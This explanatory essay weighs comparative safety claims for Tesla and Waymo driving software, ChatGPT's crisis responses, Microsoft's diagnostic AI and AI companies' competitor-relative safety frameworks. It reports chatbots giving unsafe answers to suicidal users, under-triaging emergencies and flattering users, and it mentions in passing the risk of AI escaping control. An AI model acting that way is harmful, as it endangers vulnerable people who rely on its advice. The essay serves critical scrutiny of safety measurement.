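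Tesla argues that its drivers stay alert. Only 2.5% of 513 million lane changes came within seven seconds after the car warned the driver about attention. In Tesla's European test cars, more than 90% of drivers checked a mirror, window or screen before the car changed lanes, and Tesla concluded that the system "does not induce complacency". But the test cars were Tesla's own engineering vehicles, and people testing a car for its maker are unlikely to behave like ordinary owners.

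Tesla's collision counts already include any collisions that happen because the software makes drivers careless, so evidence of complacency does not by itself refute a measured reduction in collisions. But complacency could grow as the software improves, because a driver who has not had to intervene for months has less reason to keep watching.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator, investigated what happens when drivers stop watching. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars to add stronger warnings to Autopilot. By the time NHTSA closed its investigation in April 2024, it had tied 467 crashes, at least 13 of them fatal, to problems including drivers' misuse of the system. It described a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do. It then opened a new inquiry into whether the recall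 had fixed the problem.

One of the fatal crashes led to *Benavides v. Tesla*. In 2019 a driver in Key Largo, Florida, dropped his phone and reached for it while his Model S was on Autopilot. The car ran through an intersection and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring her companion. The driver had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's speed control, and he admitted fault. In August 2025 a federal jury held Tesla one-third responsible and ordered it to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. The judge upheld the award in February 2026. One case can't establish whether Autopilot raises or lowers the number of crashes, but the verdict does mean that a company may have to pay when a driver trusts its system too much, even if the driver was mostly to blame.

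In 2022, California's motor vehicle department accused Tesla of misleading buyers with the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving", and in December 2025 an administrative judge ruled that Tesla had marketed the systems deceptively. The department gave Tesla time to change its marketing before any suspension of its licence to sell cars. In February 2026 it announced that it would not suspend the licence, because Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing. Tesla had already added "(Supervised)" to "Full Self-Driving". A rule like the one in tobacco law would have caught the problem earlier, because it treats some words, such as "light", as safety claims regardless of the small print.

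### Added travel

IIHS warns that extra robotaxi traffic could reduce or reverse the benefit of a lower crash rate. Waymo replies that overall travel would have to rise by more than 80% before its service caused a net increase in crashes, which it considers unrealistic. That is the wrong calculation, because the net effect depends on the ratio of new miles to replaced miles, which the break-even rule gives. Even a 1% rise in travel would add crashes if no robotaxi miles replaced human ones, but the service could grow very large and still reduce crashes if most robotaxi miles did.

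| Reduction per mile | New miles per replaced mile at break-even | Share of miles that must replace human driving |
|---|---|---|
| 40% (supervised Tesla, local streets) | 0.7 | 60% |
| 68% (Waymo, crashes worth reporting) | 2.1 | 32% |
| 82% (Waymo, any injury) | 4.6 | 18% |
| 95% (Waymo, serious injury) | 19 | 5% |

Each robotaxi mile ridden by someone who would otherwise have taken a train or bus adds almost a full mile of crash risk, because the train or bus still runs. The miles a robotaxi drives empty to reach its next rider also add risk. At Waymo's rate, 100 million robotaxi miles produce about 67 injury crashes. If half of those miles are empty, which is a guess based on the empty cars in the IIHS crash data, passengers ride for the other 50 million. If they had all driven those miles themselves, there would have been about 190 injury crashes. But if 64% of them would otherwise have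 taken a train or bus or stayed at home, the robotaxis would not reduce injury crashes at all. On IIHS's broader count of crashes, the reduction would disappear at 36%.

Nobody seems to have measured how Waymo's passengers would otherwise have travelled. Waymo calls its service comparable to human ride-hailing, so studies of ride-hailing are the best available guide. In a 2019 study, Henao and Marshall used data from 416 rides that one of them gave as a driver in Denver and a survey of the passengers. They estimated that ride-hailing led to about 84% more miles of driving than the passengers would otherwise have caused. If robotaxis do the same, they will add 0.84 new miles for each mile they replace, which is well below the break-even figures for Waymo. Injury crashes would still fall by about two-thirds. A much cheaper service would draw in more new travel, and enough of it could cancel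 Waymo's advantage on less serious crashes.

Tesla's margin is smaller. An owner who drives two-thirds farther because the car does most of the driving would cancel a 40% safety gain on local streets. That is a lot of extra driving for a commuter, though perhaps not for someone who moves farther from work because the car can handle the longer commute.

### Both claims under the six questions

| Question in the FDA test | Tesla, supervised | Waymo, driverless |
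|---|---|---|
| True in actual use? | Unproven against the same cars driven manually; the comparison with the average driver fails | Passes on city streets in its present areas; deaths undecided |
| Do users switch fully? | No, owners go back and forth, and must supervise every mile | Yes during a ride; how many riders would have driven is unknown |
| New use? | Unknown, with a thin margin | Unknown, with a wide margin |
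| Compared with the safest option? | Fails in the headline figure | Partly |
| Do people grasp the remaining risk? | Fails, on NHTSA's findings | Little evidence |
| Monitoring? | Weak | Better, but voluntary |

Waymo still has too few miles for a firm comparison of death rates, as the company acknowledges. Human drivers in the IIHS study were in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or one per 45 million. At that rate, they would have about six fatal crashes in the 271 million miles Waymo has driven, so only a count of zero or one would be clear statistical evidence of a reduction. Waymo also simulated real fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, with its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Simulations run by the company are not enough to establish that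 its cars reduce deaths, though they can support the claim.

Tesla's 4.4 billion miles are enough for a useful comparison of deaths, but its headline figures count collisions and do not separate deaths. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the US rate at 1.1 to 1.4 deaths per 100 million miles, so average traffic would have had roughly 50 to 60 deaths over the same distance.

Waymo's benchmark includes drunk, distracted and reckless drivers, so a sober and careful person can't assume that a Waymo is 82% safer than they are. But they would have to be more than five times safer than the average driver to match it on injury crashes. Professional drivers might be a fairer baseline for a taxi. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) used ride-hail drivers in San Francisco, but Waymo had only about a million driverless miles to compare at the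 time. Another alternative is the train, which is probably safer than a Waymo or any of these drivers.

NHTSA requires companies to report crashes but not miles, and among robotaxi operators only Waymo publishes enough data to calculate a crash rate. Crash rates also leave out dangerous driving that doesn't cause a crash. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because its cars had driven past stopped school buses. The National Transportation Safety Board is also investigating a crash in which a Waymo car struck a nine-year-old in a school zone, causing minor injuries.

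Federal regulators have more open questions about Tesla. In October 2025 NHTSA began investigating 2.88 million cars with Full Self-Driving over behaviour such as running red lights and changing lanes into oncoming traffic. Sina's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026) reports that the agency was reviewing 58 cases, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people. A year earlier it had opened a similar inquiry into about 2.4 million cars after four crashes in poor visibility. In June 2026 it began looking into a Model 3 that hit a house and killed a resident. The driver told deputies that he had been using driver assistance, according to TechSpot's *NHTSA opens new Tesla crash probe after Model 3 slams into home* (2026). Lambert's *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones* (2026) reports that in October the agency was reviewing a petition about Tesla's fleet of about 1,000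 robotaxis.

### The cost of waiting

If a machine drives more safely than people, every delay in using it also leads to deaths. In GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, the head of an association of state highway safety officials complained that the public expects automated cars to be flawless while accepting the deaths that human drivers cause. A RAND Corporation modelling study that Waymo cites found that releasing cars only slightly safer than people would prevent more harm than waiting years for much better ones.

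For Waymo, the harm from waiting is fairly easy to estimate. When its cars were driving a little over 4 million miles a week, Waymo calculated that it was preventing one serious-injury crash every eight days, or about 45 a year. That assumes every mile they drove replaced one driven by a human. If only half did, the number would be about 20. A regulator who stopped the service for a year at that scale should have expected 20 to 45 more serious-injury crashes, and would have needed good evidence of some larger danger to justify stopping it.

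Early release can also backfire. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, and in 2023 a robotaxi from Cruise, a General Motors company, dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. IIHS researchers blame those two crashes for the loss of public confidence that shut both programs down. The RAND argument applies only if the machine is at least somewhat safer than human drivers, and Tesla has not shown that its software is when no driver is supervising it.

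## Chatbots that give medical and crisis advice

Robotaxi companies have to report their crashes, but nobody keeps a similar public record of chatbots giving bad advice to people who are ill or suicidal, and usually only the user and the developer can see the conversation. AI companies still make comparative claims about such advice. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that an update to ChatGPT had cut undesired answers in mental-health conversations by 65 to 80%. A year later Microsoft reported that its diagnostic system was right more than twice as often as doctors on very hard cases. Both claims are probably true of what the companies measured, but that did not include what happened to people who took the advice.

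### ChatGPT and users in crisis

The 65 to 80% figure comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). More than 170 clinicians had helped OpenAI improve GPT-5, ChatGPT's default model, and the company compared the new version with the 15 August version. An answer counted as undesired if it did not fully comply with OpenAI's guidelines for that kind of conversation. OpenAI also estimated what share of users show signs of trouble in a given week. The numbers of people below are those shares multiplied by the 800 million weekly users ChatGPT had at the time.

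| Sign of trouble | Share of weekly users | People per week | Fewer undesired answers than August's GPT-5, in live use | Fewer than GPT-4o, as rated by clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 65% | 39% |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 65% | 52% |
| Possible heightened attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | about 80% | 42% |

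Some people show more than one of these signs, so adding the rows would count them more than once. OpenAI also warned that its estimates could change substantially as its methods improve. The estimates do not show that ChatGPT made anyone suicidal. In the US government's 2023 survey on drug use and health, about 5% of adults reported serious thoughts of suicide in the past year, so any service with hundreds of millions of users will have many who have had such thoughts.

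The last two columns use different baselines. GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model until August 2025, when GPT-5 replaced it. The columns may not be comparable, because the clinicians rated deliberately hard conversations and the other column describes live use. If they are, the August version of GPT-5 gave about 1.4 times as many undesired answers about suicide as GPT-4o, and about 1.7 times as many about psychosis or mania. Either way, a company that releases a weak model can report a large improvement when it fixes that model. OpenAI created its tests for psychosis, mania and emotional reliance only with the October update, then ran them on the August version.

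The claim has some outside support. According to MIT Media Lab's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a lab there that had earlier worked with OpenAI also found that the new model did significantly better in simulated mental health crises.

### Why the test scores do not give a number of victims

OpenAI also reported that in an automated test of more than 1,000 conversations about suicide and self-harm, the new model complied with its guidelines 91% of the time. ABC7 Bay Area's *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* (2025) reported that OpenAI admits its tools fail to direct people to crisis helplines 9% of the time, which appears to be the remainder of the 91% figure. A reader could easily multiply that 9% by 1.2 million and get 108,000 people a week.

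That calculation is wrong mainly because OpenAI deliberately chose test conversations that were likely to produce bad answers. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) describes them as typically very long and containing earlier bad answers from past models. The failure rate in ordinary use should be much lower. The FTC's smoking machine gave numbers that were too low rather than too high, but people also mistook them for real exposure.

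Failing a test also doesn't necessarily mean causing harm. An answer can break the guidelines by leaving out a helpline or by describing a method of suicide, and one that follows them can still be useless. In *GPT 5.5*, the blogger thezvi made this complaint about OpenAI's later tests, which record whether the model violated a policy, not "whether the response helps versus harms the user".

Choosing hard conversations for a test can distort even a comparison between two models. Suppose two models are equally good overall but fail on different conversations. If a company builds its test from the older model's failures, the newer one will look much better. In the automated test for psychosis and mania, compliance rose from 27% to 92%, and this effect could explain some of the rise. OpenAI's estimates from live use avoid the problem, so the company was right to base its headline on them.

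For live use, OpenAI gave only the relative reduction, so the remaining rate could be an alarming 3.5% of answers or a reassuring 0.035%.

Even the true rate of bad answers would not give the risk per person. Suppose a 65% reduction lowers that rate from 2.9% to 1%, and a person in crisis receives 50 answers. If failures are independent, the chance of getting at least one bad answer falls from about 77% to about 40%, so the number of people who get any bad answer falls by only 48%. Failures probably cluster in long conversations, which would change these figures, but OpenAI could count the affected users directly.

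OpenAI has since started to estimate failure rates in ordinary use. For its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), it had the new model rewrite the last answer in each of a broadly representative sample of recent conversations. It estimated that about 0.056% of the model's answers might violate its harassment policy before other safeguards applied. OpenAI calls the method experimental, but a failure rate in ordinary use is the right kind of number to report.

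A failure rate calculated over all answers can make unsafe answers about suicide look negligible, because most conversations have nothing to do with it. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts. If 0.001% of all answers were unsafe answers to those messages, the failure rate for those messages would be 2%.

### Growth and later models

ChatGPT's growth would cancel a 65% cut in the rate of undesired answers only if its weekly users rose 2.9-fold, from 800 million to about 2.3 billion. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported more than 900 million in February 2026, and its *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reported more than 1 billion in August 2026. If the share of users in crisis and the rate of undesired answers had both stayed at their October 2025 levels, 1 billion users would include 1.5 million people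 a week with explicit signs of suicidal planning. The number of undesired answers would still be 56% lower than with the August 2025 model and 800 million users.

The result is much less favourable with GPT-4o as the baseline. It was the default model at the end of March 2025, when ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to Digital Watch's *ChatGPT reaches 800 million weekly users as OpenAI’s value hits $500 billion*. Use has since doubled. If the clinicians' ratings held in ordinary use, total undesired answers would have risen by 22% for psychosis and mania and by 16% for emotional reliance, and fallen by 4% for suicide. This estimate is rough because the ratings come from hard conversations and OpenAI has replaced the October model several times. Still, it shows that the choice of baseline can determine whether total harm appears to have fallen.

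The share of users who ask for this kind of help may also be growing. In RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026), 19.2% of Americans aged 12 to 21 had used a chatbot for advice when they felt sad, angry, nervous or stressed, up from 13.1% a year earlier. OpenAI does not seem to have updated its 2025 estimates of users in crisis, so outsiders cannot tell whether the 0.15% figure has risen too.

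Later models have not improved steadily. In November 2025 OpenAI reported that GPT-5.1 Instant did slightly worse than the October model on the hard tests for mental health and emotional reliance. Early measurements in live use suggested, with low confidence, a slight improvement for mental health and a slight decline for reliance. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) gives failure rates on the self-harm test of 16.4% for GPT-5.1 Instant, 6.4% for GPT-5.2 Instant, 11.6% for GPT-5.3 Instant and 12.2% for GPT-5.5 Instant. The difference between the last two was not statistically significant.

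OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) reported a new relative gain, a 50% improvement in "safe-response performance" in long test conversations about suicide and self-harm. That could mean a rise from 40% to 60%, which removes a third of the failures, or from 60% to 90%, which removes three-quarters. Since no score can exceed 100%, the earlier system must have given the intended answer in at most two-thirds of these conversations. Yet in October 2025 OpenAI had reported more than 95% reliability in a different set of long conversations. The company replaces its tests once models score well on them, which is sensible for engineers but makes it impossible to follow progress from one announcement to the next.

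According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's September model improved on its predecessor in all six categories of a test for users under 18, including self-harm and emotional reliance. A month later, Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, found failures in five key areas and called ChatGPT for Teens an "unacceptable risk", according to Bonifacic's *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (2026). Safeguards meant to warn parents about suicidal teenagers also failed, according to Chakarian's *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (2026).

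These findings are compatible because the model can improve while the product fails. A parent's alert also depends on software that detects the danger and sends the message. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue that good scores for a component are necessary but do not establish that the whole system is safe.

### AI against doctors

Microsoft first claimed in June 2025 that its AI diagnosed better than doctors. King and Nori (2025), in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, reported that its system, MAI-DxO, correctly diagnosed up to 85% of difficult published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, more than four times the rate of experienced physicians. The 21 physicians, all American or British generalists, got 19.9% right. They had to work without the search engines, textbooks and colleagues that doctors can normally consult, as The Stack's *Microsoft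 says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* pointed out.

Microsoft's study, published in *Science* on 22 October 2026, had a fairer baseline. According to the company's *Building Medical Superintelligence*, the AI and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests, and the physicians could use reference materials. On very hard cases from the same journal, the AI was right 83% of the time and the physicians 36%. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

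The AI's advantage on hard cases fell from more than four times to 2.3 times, though the two studies may differ in more than the books. The advantage is still very large, with the AI making 73% fewer errors on the hard cases and 62% fewer on the emergency ones in the 2026 figures. A specialist would be the natural comparison for a rare disease, because a generalist who was stuck would refer the patient to one. This objection is weaker for the emergency cases.

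Simulated cases also leave out much of medical practice. Simulated patients answer clear questions clearly, while real patients may forget a symptom or be embarrassed by it. Published cases always have a diagnosis to find, so they can't show how often the system would send healthy people for needless tests. The study supports the claim that the software diagnoses better than generalists when both get good information, but it does not show that a person at home would be better off asking a chatbot.

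### What happens when the public asks

In a randomised study published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 British adults medical scenarios written by doctors and asked them what might be wrong and what to do, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups used a chatbot (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

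| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the same chatbots | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People who used chatbots chose the right level of care no more often than the control group, and they were somewhat worse at naming a relevant condition.

Part of the gap arose because many people left out important symptoms. The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in roughly 70% of conversations, down from 95% when they had the whole scenario. More of the gap arose after the chatbots replied. They typically suggested just over two conditions, most of them wrong, and people often picked the wrong one or forgot the right one. Small differences in wording also changed the advice. When two people described very similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain, the chatbot told one to lie down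 in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

The participants were acting out a written scenario. Someone in real pain might describe it better or try harder, which could narrow the gap. But a frightened person might also do worse, and the scenario gave every participant a complete list of symptoms to copy.

All three chatbots are now old. Newer ones know more, but knowledge of conditions was not the problem, since the old models already scored 95% when tested without human users. A newer model would help if it asked better questions and gave one clear recommendation. HealthBench, which grades models on health conversations using physician-written criteria, does not measure this well because the conversations are fixed. Even on that benchmark, OpenAI reported a slightly lower length-adjusted score for GPT-5.5 (56.5) than for GPT-5 (57.7). Tests with simulated users are no substitute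 for tests with real people either, because the simulated patients in Bean and colleagues' study did much better than the real participants.

The models themselves may also still be weak at choosing the right level of care. In another *Nature Medicine* study from 2026, Ramaswamy and colleagues gave written cases to ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's product for medical questions, and it recommended too little urgency in 52% of the emergencies. No equally large trial seems to have repeated the Bean experiment with the public and the latest models, so there is no good evidence that the gap has closed.

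### Doctors who lean on the machine

If untrained people get little benefit from a chatbot, one solution is to give the AI to doctors. But doctors could become complacent, and then lose their own skills or accept wrong advice.

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from four colonoscopy centres in Poland. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology*, studied how often experienced doctors working without AI found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4% of those they examined without it afterwards, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

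This was not a randomised trial, and the patients may have changed. The centres also did 1,382 colonoscopies in the three months after AI was introduced, up from 795 in the three months before, so tired doctors could explain some of the drop. Three months is a short time to lose a skill. It may be more likely that the doctors had got used to the software pointing things out and paid less attention without it.

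AI does help while it is in use. In trials that Hassan and colleagues pooled in 2023, it raised the share of patients with a detected adenoma from about 36% to 44%, a relative gain of nearly a quarter. The Polish drop in detection without AI was about a fifth. If both figures held in the same hospital, using AI in fewer than about half of its examinations would leave its patients worse off overall than if it had never adopted AI. Dual use among smokers poses the same problem.

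Trials with deliberately wrong advice show that doctors often follow it:

- Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists grade mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced were right 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.
- Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all had 20 hours of training in the use of AI. Those who received ChatGPT advice with errors in three of six cases scored 73% on diagnosis, compared with 85% for those who received advice without errors.
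- Jabbour and colleagues (2023) gave 457 American clinicians cases of acute breathing failure. An ordinary AI model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points from 73%, while a deliberately biased one lowered it by 11.3 points. Showing them what the model had based its answer on did not repair the damage.

None of these trials measures the net effect of a good system, because the researchers chose how often the advice would be wrong. Based on the Jabbour figures, the gains and losses would balance if about one clinician in five had the biased model. A system as accurate as Microsoft's could do clearly more good than harm, provided its errors are no harder to spot.

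Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, worked with OpenAI to test a tool that checked clinicians' decisions in the background during ordinary visits and warned them of possible mistakes. Across 39,849 visits, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it, though patients did not report significantly better outcomes. The tool's design may have helped, because clinicians reached their own view before seeing any warning.

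### When the alternative is nothing

Whether a chatbot does harm also depends on what it replaces. In NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026), Laura Reiley describes the death of her daughter, Sophie Rottenberg, who was 29. Rottenberg had a therapist, parents and a best friend, but told only ChatGPT that she was thinking of suicide. For her, the relevant baseline was a person who could have intervened. One case cannot show that she would otherwise have told someone, but it shows why fewer undesired answers may not be enough, since even a perfectly worded reply can take the place of a conversation with a human.

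Many other people have no therapist. EMARKETER's *New mental health safeguards for ChatGPT are working, OpenAI says* describes a 2025 survey of 499 Americans with ongoing mental health conditions who had used chatbots. Almost half had used them for mental health support, most often because of access (90%) and cost (70%).

For these people, the best evidence of benefit is the Therabot trial by Heinz and colleagues (2025), in *NEJM AI*. The Dartmouth College researchers gave 106 adults a chatbot built for therapy and put 104 others on a waiting list. All had symptoms of depression or anxiety or were at high risk of an eating disorder. Among those with the chatbot, depression symptoms fell by 51% on average and anxiety symptoms by 31%. Both improvements were significantly larger than in the waiting-list group.

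Comparing a treatment with a waiting list tends to make the treatment look better, because people on the list know they are getting nothing. Therabot also differs from ChatGPT because clinicians helped write the conversations it learned from and staff monitored its messages during the trial. The trial shows that a supervised, purpose-built chatbot can be much better than nothing. It did not compare Therabot with a human therapist, and it provides little evidence about general chatbots used without supervision.

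Suppose a chatbot does 1 unit of good for each user who has no other help, and 4 units of harm to each user who would otherwise have talked to a person. It then does net good only if fewer than one user in five would have talked to a person. Nobody knows the real numbers. In the RAND survey, 63% of the young people who asked chatbots for mental health advice had told no one about it. But those who had recently talked to a doctor about their mental health were more likely to use chatbots, which suggests that many use both. Using both isn't necessarily harmful, and might help if they told the doctor. Of the young people who asked chatbots for advice, 92% found it at least somewhat helpful, though the researchers warned that chatbots flatter their users.

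Companionship is harder to assess than advice. *About 12% of U.S. teens turn to AI for emotional support* (Silberling, 2026) reports a Pew survey in which 16% of American teenagers used AI for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice. In a 2025 Common Sense Media survey, which defined "AI companions" broadly, 72% of teenagers had tried one and about a third had used one for social interaction or relationships. Experiments by De Freitas and colleagues found that talking to an AI companion temporarily reduced loneliness about as much as talking to a person did. These findings do not settle whether months of use leave a teenager with fewer friends.

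Taking chatbots away can also do harm. In October 2025 Character.AI, which offers conversations with invented characters, announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18. It was under pressure from lawsuits over teenage suicides, and the decision may well have protected some children. Others may have moved to a chatbot with weaker safeguards or lost the only thing they confided in. A warning that every chatbot is dangerous would hide the differences in risk between them, as the warning that no tobacco product is safe does for tobacco.

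### The six questions and the missing data

| Question in the FDA test | OpenAI: 65 to 80% fewer undesired answers | Microsoft: right more often than doctors |
|---|---|---|
| True in actual use? | Probably, for the October 2025 update; effect on users unknown | Yes in simulated cases; unproven with patients |
| Do users switch fully? | Largely, since OpenAI changed the default and rerouted sensitive chats from other models | Unknown; many people use chatbots and doctors |
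| New use? | Weekly users doubled in 17 months; the reasons are unclear | Unknown |
| Compared with the safest option? | No, only with earlier versions of ChatGPT | Partly; generalists with books, but not specialists |
| Do people grasp the remaining risk? | Little evidence | Doubtful, since even doctors follow wrong advice |
| Monitoring? | By the company, voluntarily | No evidence yet from routine use |

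Testing Microsoft's claim would require a trial with real patients, which other researchers could run, but testing OpenAI's requires records that only OpenAI has. These include the number of undesired answers per thousand conversations with people in crisis, how serious those answers were, and how many users received several. OpenAI may also know whether people opened the helpline link it gave them and whether they came back in a worse state. It cannot see most deaths or hospital admissions, so researchers would have to link its records to medical ones, with users' consent.

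OpenAI's investigators at first searched conversations for fraud, foreign influence and child exploitation, but not for signs of self-harm or distress, according to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group of reviewers who cannot keep up with the disturbing messages.

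In a December 2025 letter, a group of US state Attorneys General (2025) asked OpenAI and twelve other companies to log incidents publicly, publish statistics on complaints, release safety results before launching a model and allow independent audits. Those measures would help, but calculating the rate of incidents also requires the total number of conversations.

OpenAI could answer much of the question with methods it already uses. Before it launches a model, it gives the old and new versions to different groups of users and compares the models' answers. If it assigns those groups at random, it could also compare what the users did next. It could also test each new model on the same sample of ordinary crisis conversations and publish the failure rate each time, along with the number of people in crisis that week.

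## Safety policies that measure risk against competitors' models

OpenAI measured its October 2025 update against its own earlier models. AI companies also compare their models with their competitors', and some do so when deciding how many precautions to take. These comparisons appear in *safety frameworks*, the published policies that list the dangerous capabilities developers test for and the safeguards they require. The frameworks cover disasters, such as a biological attack planned with a model's help or an AI system that escapes human control. Some companies allow themselves to weaken their safeguards if a competitor has released an equally dangerous model with weaker ones.

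The argument for measuring risk against competitors' models depends on *marginal risk*, the risk an AI model adds to a stated baseline, as opposed to the total risk. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with safety frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to marginal risk relative to competitors. The six were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. The paper, by staff at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a London nonprofit, accepts marginal risk as a sensible idea in general. It objects to using a competitor as the baseline, because a company could then lower its safeguards in the belief that this changes nothing, when in fact total risk goes up.

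### Four baselines

Marginal risk became a common term in AI policy largely through Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues' *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). Writing about open models, whose weights (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour) anyone can download, they argued that risk which exists anyway should not count against a new model. If a model only repeats instructions that a search engine would find, withholding it protects nobody. Anyone who calls a model dangerous should therefore first describe the existing risk and defences, then give evidence of what the model adds. Many earlier studies of misuse had skipped that comparison.

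The principle is sound, and the break-even rule uses it too when it leaves out people whose risk is the same either way. Nobody has good data on how often AI will contribute to a catastrophe, but a company may be able to estimate a difference in risk even when it can't estimate the total.

The answer depends heavily on the baseline. Suppose the yearly risk of some disaster is 100 units in a world without AI and 240 once a new model is available:

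| Baseline | Risk at the baseline | Risk the new model adds |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 100 | 140% |
| AI as of a fixed date, such as 2023 | 120 | 100% |
| The developer's last model | 200 | 20% |
| A competitor's current model | 240 | 0% |

All four figures are correct, and a company that published only the last one would be telling the truth. In *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, Alaga and Chen describe two kinds of baseline. A "pre-AI" baseline leaves out modern AI systems but may include technology up to about 2023, while a "post-AI" baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. They found that developers did not consistently say which they used.

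### What the companies allow themselves

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has the most explicit clause. If another developer releases a model with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may reduce the safeguards it requires in that area. It must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened and judge that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". It must also announce the change, keep its own safeguards "more protective" than the other company's and provide evidence that they are. OpenAI says the other company's release would raise the baseline risk and limit how much its own safeguards could achieve. Fortune (2025) reported immediate criticism of the clause.

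*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced it was rewriting the framework. Two weeks later, OpenAI was still applying the existing version in *Path to Astra*, which designated its Astra model as the first to reach the framework's "Critical" level for cybersecurity. The April 2025 clause therefore still seems to be in force, but it may not be for long.

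Google DeepMind had no such provision in its first framework, in 2024. In February 2025 it added that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. It removed that line in September 2025 but still described some safeguards as having much less "social value" if the rest of the industry does not use them. It may also lower the security around a model that is not meaningfully more capable than publicly available models with weaker security, reasoning that extra security would then bring little benefit.

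Meta's February 2025 framework includes the comparison in its definition of danger. A model reaches the "critical" threshold only if a catastrophe "would not occur without this particular model". Read literally, this could keep two equally dangerous models below the threshold, because each could enable the catastrophe without the other. Microsoft and Amazon ask more generally how much a model adds to the tools people already have. None of the three companies justifies its comparison in detail.

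### Anthropic's changing rule

Anthropic has changed its rule on competitors more than once. In September 2023 it allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments. It widened the exception in October 2024. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, still promised to keep risks "below acceptable levels". But if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic "might decide to lower" its own safeguards, because "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". If it did, it would also acknowledge the overall risk from AI and press the US government to regulate it.

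Version 3.0, in February 2026, dropped the general promise. Anthropic now separates the precautions it plans to take regardless of what others do from those it recommends to the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" alone. Its main reason is that if one company paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". When it announced the change, Anthropic (2026) also admitted that its capability thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than it expected, and said that governments had been slow to act and that one company might be unable to put the strictest safeguards in place.

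The latest version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), 3.4, took effect on 8 July. Its Appendix A has three commitments that depend on competitors:

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delay development and release until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
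| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay until it can |
| It has strong evidence that a competitor uses a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

Version 3's two commitments to delay apply only if Anthropic has no close competitor or all its close competitors are careful. They don't cover the most worrying case, in which a competitor has an equally capable model and poor safeguards, or cases where Anthropic can't tell how good a competitor's safeguards are. Under version 2, a careless competitor triggered an exception to a general promise. Anthropic adds in version 3 that it would "strongly consider pausing" in other cases too.

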